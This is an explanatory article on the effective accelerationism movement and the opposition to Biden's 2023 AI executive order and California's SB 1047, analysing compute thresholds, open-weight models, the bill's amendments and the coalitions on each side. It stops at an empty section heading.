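# Effective accelerationism and the campaign against California's SB 1047

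## Effective accelerationism and the 2023 executive order on AI

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and advocates developing artificial intelligence and other technology as fast as possible, with little state control. Its founders and sympathisers fought two attempts to regulate the most powerful AI models: an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. They did so alongside investors, startup founders and open-source programmers, many of whom had no interest in the movement's philosophy.

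### Origins

The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and part of it funds work on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Accelerationism is an older body of thought, associated mainly with the British philosopher Nick Land, about how capitalism and technology remake society as they speed up. In May 2022, four people writing as Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle published a newsletter with the earliest known reference to e/acc. Jezos announced the ideology on Twitter the same month, and *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes reactions ranging from approval to bafflement.

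The movement was hostile to EA early on. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online audio conversation, "Beff" recalls that the founders met in such conversations and bonded over mocking EA, AI safety and the "hallmonitor complex" of people who seek to control others' lives. Members of the movement call those who want to slow or regulate AI because of catastrophic risk "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

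In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024) introduces him as the founder of an AI startup, Extropic. Two investors had by then given the label a much larger audience. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. On 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his order, Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,200 words in praise of technology, markets and growth. He listed Beff Jezos among its "patron saints" and existential risk among its enemy ideas.

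### The case against regulation

The founders did not write their case out as a formal argument, but their texts and Andreessen's supply the parts of one:

1. The risk that AI wipes out humanity is negligible.
2. Many AIs competing in a market are safer than AI under central control.
3. Delay costs lives that AI would have saved.
4. Governments should therefore not slow AI down.

On extinction, Andreessen had argued in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", that a machine has no goals of its own and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Beff gave a different and stranger argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of propositions from July 2022. Living matter captures energy and turns it into entropy, and on Beff's reading of the physicist Jeremy England, the universe favours futures with more of such matter in them. Beff treats intelligence and capitalism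 as later forms of the same adaptive process, and says nobody need worry that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will take over, because they would lose out to conscious ones. But Beff also writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the argument could show at most that consciousness of some kind survives, and it leaves open whether human beings do.

The argument about markets is stronger. Beff borrows the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness increases at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. He applies this to firms and technologies, arguing that regulation suppresses variety and that a society with less variety adapts more slowly. He adds that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, with incomplete information, and that a corrupt or mistaken central authority spreads its errors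 to everything below it. Economists since Friedrich Hayek have made similar points against central planning, but they are weaker when applied to catastrophe. Fitness in Fisher's theorem means reproductive success, and a product can spread because it sells while harming people who never bought it. Trial and error also requires someone to survive the errors, and whether anyone would is in dispute. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong thread, defends Beff against the charge of welcoming a murderous AI and says the real disagreement is over whether markets by themselves make AI behave well.

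Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that when people hold back AI, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". A sympathetic contributor to another LessWrong thread, *What is up with e/acc*, writes that the movement sees people who want to slow AI as similar to people who would have stalled or banned penicillin. The contributor describes most of e/acc as apolitical and says its members simply expect technology to make lives longer and better. Another commenter replied that many members care more about AI as humanity's successor.

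A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose a rule delays useful AI by *T* years, that AI would save *L* lives a year, and that the rule lowers by Δ*p* the probability of a catastrophe that kills *N* people. Counting only lives, the rule is worth having when

Δ*p* × *N* > *L* × *T*.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, *L* is 6 million. With *N* at 8 billion, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. So the argument against delay holds only if the risk is very small or regulation does nothing to reduce it. When *T* is close to zero, as with a duty to send the government a report, almost no lives are lost to delay, so opponents of the duty have to show that it will lead to something worse.

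### Computation and open weights

Both the executive order and SB 1047 identify AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common rough estimate of the total for a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs.

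A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Regulators like it because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Training computation is a rough proxy for capability. Cheaper chips bring more developers over a fixed threshold, and better training methods let more capable models stay under it.

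An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The campaigners usually called such models "open source". Ho and Liang (2024) call that usage loose because a model's openness depends on its weights, documentation, data and computing as well as its source code. Open weights matter to regulators mainly because a developer cannot recall them after publication, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

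### What the order required

Most of the order instructs federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, therefore classes it as applying mainly to government. Section 4.2 was the part that alarmed e/acc. It relies on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

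The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". A dual-use foundation model, by the order's definition, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. Companies had to report:

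- training runs under way or in planning, and how they protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and what security surrounded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The definition is broad, and the Commerce Department was to decide which models it covered in practice. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that SB 1047 later reused. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

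A separate rule required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Under the interim definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly the capacity of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI processor of the time. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

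Section 4.6 of the executive order required the Commerce Department to gather views on the risks and benefits of publishing model weights and to send the president a report with recommendations within 270 days.

These sections did not cap the computation a developer could use, create a licence, or let officials stop a training run or a release. A company that planned to post its weights online had to say how it protected them, but the order set no minimum level of protection. Two provisions could still be read as signs of later restrictions. The open-weights consultation was to consider "regulatory" mechanisms, and section 4.4 asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on overseeing the training, publication and use of models that might help to make weapons of mass destruction.

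### The reaction

Andreessen changed his profile on X (formerly Twitter) to read "Techno-optimist. E/acc. Legalize math." The startup founder Suhail Doshi talked of lawsuits. Others wrote that any restriction on code was unconstitutional. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, objected to regulating computing power as such. Brian Chau, who was on the same side and later ran the lobbying group Alliance for the Future, was less alarmed.

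The angrier posts described the order inaccurately, but they were more reasonable as a forecast. The order put the terms "model weight" and "dual-use foundation model" and a threshold of 10^26 operations into government policy, and officials can write the next rule more easily when they already have a definition. California borrowed the threshold for SB 1047 within months, which supports this.

Andreessen Horowitz set out its objections in a letter to Biden, published on 3 November 2023. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz signed it, along with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. The Press Herald also names Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Meta and Mistral released open-weight models and had a clear commercial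 reason to defend them, so signing the letter does not show that someone was an accelerationist.

McNamara (2023), an engineer who says he signed the letter, writes in *Open Source AI* that the letter's main complaint was the order's broad definitions, which he thought would stifle open development. According to the Press Herald article, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that reporting to the government would probably make new tools harder and more expensive to build. Tan warned in the same article against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy".

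Most of this criticism does not apply to the order as it stood, because its reporting threshold for models was 10^26 operations. Llama 2 fell short of that by a factor of about 120. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a real training run, so a model at the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A startup that could not spend that much on one model had nothing to report about its models, and the paperwork would have added little to the costs of one that could. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who favour open models, noted at the time that no open project had come near the threshold, and welcomed the absence of any licensing or liability rule. Critics could fairly object that the threshold was provisional. The Commerce Department could change it, and if the department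 left it alone, more developers would reach it each year as chips improved.

Horowitz went further in an interview in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), calling parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is regulation that ends up serving established firms at the expense of rivals and the public. There was some basis for the suspicion. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all welcomed regulation in some form, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that he supported licences for AI. An Andreessen Horowitz op-ed in The Wall Street Journal cited a precedent from around the turn of the century, when Microsoft questioned the security of Linux, the free operating system that competed with its own. A licensing requirement might well have shut out newcomers, but the order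 contained none, and its reporting duties fell on the firms accused of capturing it. It also told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot programme to give researchers computing power, data and models, which dominant firms seem unlikely to have asked for.

### The claim that AI was no longer a black box

According to the letter, advocates of safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, whose reasoning nobody can follow, but recent advances had "resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. This sentence got more attention later than it did at the time. Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in written evidence to the UK Parliament. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, repeated it to a US Senate forum on 6 December, writing that the industry had "now solved this problem".

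Researchers had not solved the problem of understanding what goes on inside AI models. In May 2024 Chris Olah, who leads research on this problem at the AI company Anthropic, told The New York Times in an interview about a success that "there are lots of other challenges ahead of us". Nearly a year later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published an essay called "The Urgency of Interpretability" because the work was still far from done. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. By June 2024 both he and Casado had conceded on X that its claim that the problem had been solved was false.

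The error damages the letter's argument as well as its authors' credibility. Casado argues that open models are safe because thousands of people read open code and find its flaws. That works for software because programmers can read it. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and a person who downloads them can test how the model behaves but cannot tell what it will do next by reading them. Open weights do let outside researchers run experiments that a closed model would not allow, which is a good reason to want them, though a more modest one than the one in the letter.

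### What became of the order

The reporting duty took effect in a limited way. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to demand information from the developers of the most powerful systems. In September the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports and the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but never finished it. While the order was in force, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Going by public figures, even the largest American open-weight model stayed under the threshold during that period.

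The fear that the government would restrict open weights had more basis than the text of the order suggests. The Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), a submission to the consultation, cites a report in The Atlantic that the Commerce Department was considering a "blockade" on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs. It also quotes Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, who said in December 2023 that his team was discussing large language models. But the department's report to the president, published on 30 July 2024, found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the ability to act if the evidence changed. In January 2025, the department introduced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations,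 but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap that rule too.

The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The second complaint owed more to disputes over bias and free speech than to e/acc. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that Donald Trump planned to scale the order back and that Casado was "cautiously optimistic" about federal policy. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he issued a replacement that directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI (Federal Register, 2025).

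Proposals of the kind that e/acc had feared returned under Trump. In July 2026, after a report that some of his officials wanted to limit open models, Nvidia published an open letter against any such ban. Lichtenberg (2026) counts 25 companies among the signatories, including Microsoft, which had once opposed Linux. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese open models the year before. The administration also took up government review of powerful models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* traces this idea to the Biden years and says Trump's own officials had mocked it. The resulting order, number 14409, makes the review voluntary. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that its standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner,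 2026).

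## What SB 1047 required and the arguments against it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required companies to do the safety work that Biden's order only made them report on, and it would have let California's attorney general sue them if they did not. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists 12 versions of the text between February and September. Many of the best-known objections concern wording that Wiener later changed, so whether an objection is right often depends on when it was made.

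### The final text

The bill that reached Governor Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed its main duties on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

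A developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", including some that other people made. Such derivatives were unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
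- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

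Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol set out how the developer would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown, and the public would see a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer made that judgement itself and did not need a licence or official approval.

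Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. A senior officer would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner without retaliation, even about a model too small for the bill to cover. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

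### How the text changed

The version that the Senate considered in the spring, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, had no cost floor. It also covered models below 10^26 operations if they could be expected to perform similarly. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade association Chamber of Progress objected that developers had to affirm that a model "does not have a hazardous capability" before they had begun to test it. The complaint was fair, but it overstated the clause's reach. According to LegiPlex, the text of 5 June allowed developers to claim a "limited duty exemption" by making this affirmation, but did not require them to.

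Wiener then added the $100 million floor, telling Transformer, in *Wiener*, that "we're not looking to cover startups". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June, according to its *SB 1047* (2024). The Assembly's appropriations committee made the last large revision on 15 August. The table compares the final text with the 3 July version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

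| Provision | 3 July | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, no perjury clause |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Models a developer must be able to shut down | "A covered model", and derivatives it controls | Covered models and derivatives it controls |
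| Fines on developers for safety breaches | For any breach from 2026 | Only for a breach that causes harm or an imminent threat |
| Yearly audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division, board of five | Existing Government Operations Agency, board of nine |

The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

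### Startups and the growth of computing

Andreessen Horowitz's detailed critique, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent to Wiener on 2 August, calls the $100 million floor "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than that on training. Its evidence is that many startups had raised more than $100 million, but the bill counted only the cost of computation for a single model, and startups also spend the money they raise on salaries, failed experiments and other models. Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote in his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". The bill had no exemption for young companies, and a startup that spent enough on one model would have had the same duties as Google.

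The firm also forecast that growth in computing would soon bring "a large number of startups" under the bill. It cited an estimate that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year, and counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning an already covered model. The three models (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably OpenAI's GPT-4) were trained from scratch, so their threshold was 10^26. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached it.

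The cost floor weakens the forecast further. At 2024 rental prices, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. The letter appeals to Moore's law. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same training run would cost $70 million in 2026 and $35 million in 2028, and the bill would no longer cover it. The letter compares the thresholds to 1990s export controls that would now apply to smartphones, but those controls had no cost floor.

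But the largest models become more expensive. If the computation used to train them grows 4.1-fold a year while its price falls by about 30%, spending on them nearly triples each year. A company that spent $10 million on its best model in 2024 and kept pace would pass $100 million in a little over two years. By public estimates, Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, passed 10^26 operations with Grok 3 in February 2025. It had raised more than $10 billion by then. Growth in spending would have brought new developers under the bill, but only those able to spend $100 million on one model.

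The firm's argument was stronger on fine-tuning, because the July threshold had no cost floor. At the same prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million in 2024 and would cost about $10 million by 2028 and less after that. The August amendments fixed this by adding a $10 million floor that no agency could lower.

### Prison and fines

Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim referred to the annual certification under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a mistaken prediction about a model would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about the law but made a better argument, that officers would have to swear to the size of possible harms and the chance that their precautions would fail, both matters of judgement. The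 firm said lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. That outcome is plausible, but it is much less serious than prison for an honest mistake.

The August amendments removed the perjury clause. Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing law on false documents would still apply to the new statements. Brian Chau welcomed the change in his newsletter, From the New World, as the end of a plan for "arresting researchers for publishing open source models", but neither the July text nor the final one made publishing a model a crime. Chau added that the bill still fined researchers "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company".

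The maximum fine was 10% of the model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for each later one, or about $10 million and $30 million for a run that cost just over $100 million. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek these fines for any breach from 1 January 2026, including a late incident report. Wiener had written that the state could sue only if "a catastrophe then occurs", but the text in print two days later did not contain that limit.

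The final text limited these fines to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach $500 million. The blogger thezvi says in *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed defence of the bill, that a fine required a critical harm, but the bill's text did not require one. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, with no fixed limit. Chau's small company was still in little danger, because it would first have had to spend $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one.

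### Open-weight models

Critics said the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would end the release of model weights, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are published. The July text required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" without specifying who controlled it, and Andreessen Horowitz took this to include downloaded copies. Wiener had said that an amendment already made it "crystal clear" that the requirement did not cover those copies. The amendment was not that clear, but his reading was the better one, because the text treated an unmodified copy as a derivative and required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. The August amendments applied the same limit to covered models, which ended the dispute.

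The firm also argued that every model would need a kill switch, since nobody could know before training whether the bill would cover it, and that hackers would exploit the switches. But a developer can estimate a model's computation and cost before training, and could meet the shutdown requirement by turning off its own servers. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and long-standing advocate of open-source software, supported the bill and compared the shutdown provision to a circuit breaker.

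Liability for derivatives was a more serious problem. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports the worry that this liability would discourage companies like Meta from publishing weights, which many startups use. If a large firm published the weights of a covered model and a startup spent $2 million fine-tuning it, the money would buy about 1.4 × 10^24 operations at the prices above, a twentieth of the fine-tuning threshold.

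Under the July text, the startup was not a "developer" and had no duties for this work. The definition of a derivative added to the duties of the original developer, not those of the person who made the changes, although Andreessen Horowitz claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law". The startup's version was a derivative, so the large firm had to provide reasonable assurance that this version would not pose an unreasonable risk. The firm had to plan the tests for this before it trained the original model, without knowing who would modify it or how.

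Calvin points out that the startup still had no obligations under the final text. The large firm's position was less clear. thezvi says it remained responsible for any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, but the final definition counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than that. Read literally, this made the firm responsible for a stranger's $20 million modification but not for a $200 one that removed the safeguards, which looks like a drafting error.

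That error would have given the firm little protection. Its safety protocol had to assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The original model could also "materially enable" a harm that someone caused with a retrained copy. A court would probably have required the firm to take reasonable care over cheap modifications as well.

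A firm that wanted to publish weights therefore had to judge what strangers could do with them. It could publish only if neither the model nor a retrained version posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm. A competitor might still sell access to an equally capable model behind filters and monitoring, so the bill was harder on open release in this respect, both before and after the amendments. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* argues that the bill "requires the impossible from open-source developers". *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, replies that ending a developer's responsibility as soon as anyone fine-tunes its model would be close to having no rules for open models, because their safeguards are "trivial to undo".

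Both points are sound, but they don't settle whether anyone should publish a model that could help to cause a catastrophe once its safeguards are gone. The question was hypothetical in August 2024, when the largest open model, Llama 3.1, had used little more than a third of the threshold of 10^26 operations. If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year, an open model would have passed the threshold about eight months later.

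### Thresholds and testing

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to "arbitrary thresholds not backed in science", in a passage Chau quotes. Wiener defended 10^26 as a way to exclude models that testers had already examined and that evidence suggested could not cause a critical harm. That is a good reason to exempt smaller models, but it does not show that larger ones are dangerous. It also hardly applies to future models that achieve more with less computation. The spring version had covered those through its clause on similar performance. Removing the clause made it clearer to developers whether the bill applied to them, but meant that a small and dangerous model could escape it.

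Andreessen Horowitz complained that the new regulator could change the thresholds without "guardrails". The final bill required the Government Operations Agency to consider scientific evidence, federal rules and the views of industry and open-source developers, and its board had to approve any change. The agency could not change the cost floors.

Lofgren also argued that safety testing was too immature to support legal requirements, and Andreessen Horowitz similarly pointed to the lack of standard benchmarks. This was among the best objections to the July text, which required developers to name, before training, tests and results "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" of safety. No such tests existed for most of the harms in the bill. The final version required a testing procedure designed with reasonable care, and records of the actual tests before release. A court could then compare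 a developer's precautions with those of other developers of similarly powerful models.

However, the amendments made the timing worse by moving the first audits up from 2028 to 2026, before the agency's January 2027 deadline for issuing its rules for auditors.

### Research and misuse

Chau's main complaint after the amendments was that the bill punished "AI research instead of bad actors". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already prohibits biological weapons, weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks, and that rules for technology usually begin when a product reaches consumers. This description of the bill was accurate even after the amendments, because developers had duties before training began and before anyone had misused a model, though only for models that cost more than almost any academic project.

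Wiener replied that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, whatever the model cost. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for "pure economic loss". But a contract with a user does not bind the victims of a biological attack, and their losses would not be purely economic. Criminal law also does little about a company that helps an attacker through carelessness. The remaining disagreement is whether the state should require precautions or rely on lawsuits and prosecutions afterwards.

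### Leaving California, and China

Y Combinator said that companies outside California would escape the bill, giving developers "a massive incentive" to leave. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz noted that the bill did not say so, and neither did the final text. The firm argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, and that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states. For the second point it cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork, most of which came from farms in other states.

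California therefore could probably have regulated models offered to its residents, and a company would have gained little by moving its headquarters to Texas. It is less certain whether the state could also have set rules for a training run in Texas. The more realistic danger was that companies would withhold products from California. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had recently said they would hold back some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Wiener thought developers would not give up a market the size of the world's fifth-largest economy.

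The firm also warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that the bill would weaken America's lead. To do that, the bill would have had to slow the leading American developers or stop them from publishing weights that others build on. Wiener said the large laboratories had already promised to do the safety testing, and its cost would have been small compared with that of a training run of $100 million or more. The argument about China therefore depends largely on the argument about open weights, where the critics had a stronger case.

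## Who campaigned against SB 1047, and how

Accelerationists were a small part of the opposition to SB 1047. They campaigned alongside investors, technology companies, academics, trade associations and members of Congress, who opposed the bill for their own reasons.

### The accelerationists

The movement's clearest link to organised lobbying is Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit set up "to oppose the escalating panic around AI". Its *About Us* page lists Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos) as a board member. The computer scientist Perry Metzger chairs the board, and Brian Chau was executive director during the fight over the bill. The group was small but could look larger in lists of opponents. Chamber of Progress counted it among the industry groups against the bill, then named Metzger and another board member, Jon Askonas, as "issue experts" without mentioning their connection to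 it.

Verdon also signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill, as did Chau and the chief technology officer of Verdon's company, Extropic. By mid-September it had 228 signatures, at least four of them duplicates. Three Berkeley computer scientists headed the list, and most of the others were startup founders, engineers and investors. Verdon added a comment that the bill would hurt "primarily small startups who would be paralyzed by the regulatory ambiguity". His comment reads much like those of the other founders, with no mention of entropy or the future of consciousness.

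### Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who had both put "e/acc" in their profiles, had far more money and reach. After the veto, the AI researcher Andrew Ng thanked both men in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He thanked Tan for organising Y Combinator against the bill, and credited Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz with organising "significant community efforts".

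Both firms stood to lose money if the bill burdened the largest AI developers or cut startups off from open models. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in August that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. The two firms said they spoke for "little tech", but The American Prospect reported that both had invested in OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz also had a stake in Meta, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board. An investor with these holdings had good reason to oppose the bill without being an accelerationist, so the campaign does not show how much the philosophy mattered.

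### Allies with other reasons

Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group, wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, such as non-consensual deepfake pornography, and not the technology itself. He also ran a fund that starts AI companies and sat on Amazon's board. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI. *Lies and deception*, a polemic co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, points out that Li did not disclose Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her AI company, valued at $1 billion. Yann LeCun signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University, though he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

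Meta told Wiener in June that the bill would discourage the release of open-weight models like its own Llama, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched with more than 50 other organisations, had raised similar concerns in May. Context Fund, a smaller group, published a legal analysis of the bill and claimed to write on behalf of California's scientists and startups.

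Google and OpenAI were among the few companies likely to train models above the bill's threshold. Open source does not explain their opposition, because they kept the weights of their best models private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for regulation in May 2023, which led many people to suspect an attempt at regulatory capture. Some opponents said the same of SB 1047, including Shivani Mitra of the open-source developer Nous Research, who called it an attempt at capture "by powerful monopolies". But Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

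Trade associations represented many of the same companies. Chamber of Progress's members included Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

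Eight House Democrats from California also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren organised their letter, and she and two other signatories, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represented parts of Silicon Valley. The American Prospect examined each of these three members' top 20 career contributors and found more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees. Former Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who issued a separate statement, disclosed household holdings of between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These figures show close ties to the industry, but they do not show that money decided anyone's position on the bill, because the donations cover whole careers and the companies are also major employers in the region.

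### The bill's supporters

Some of the bill's supporters were as enthusiastic about technology as its opponents. Elon Musk endorsed it in late August (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*), although his company xAI was likely to fall under it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also backed it. In November 2023 he had answered Andreessen's manifesto with "d/acc", a version of accelerationism that prioritizes defensive technologies.

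Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, supported the bill. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it in a letter to Newsom on 9 September. Anthropic did not quite endorse the bill, but said after the August amendments that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the service workers' union SEIU California also supported SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* quotes Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, as writing that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI.

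### From the Senate vote to September

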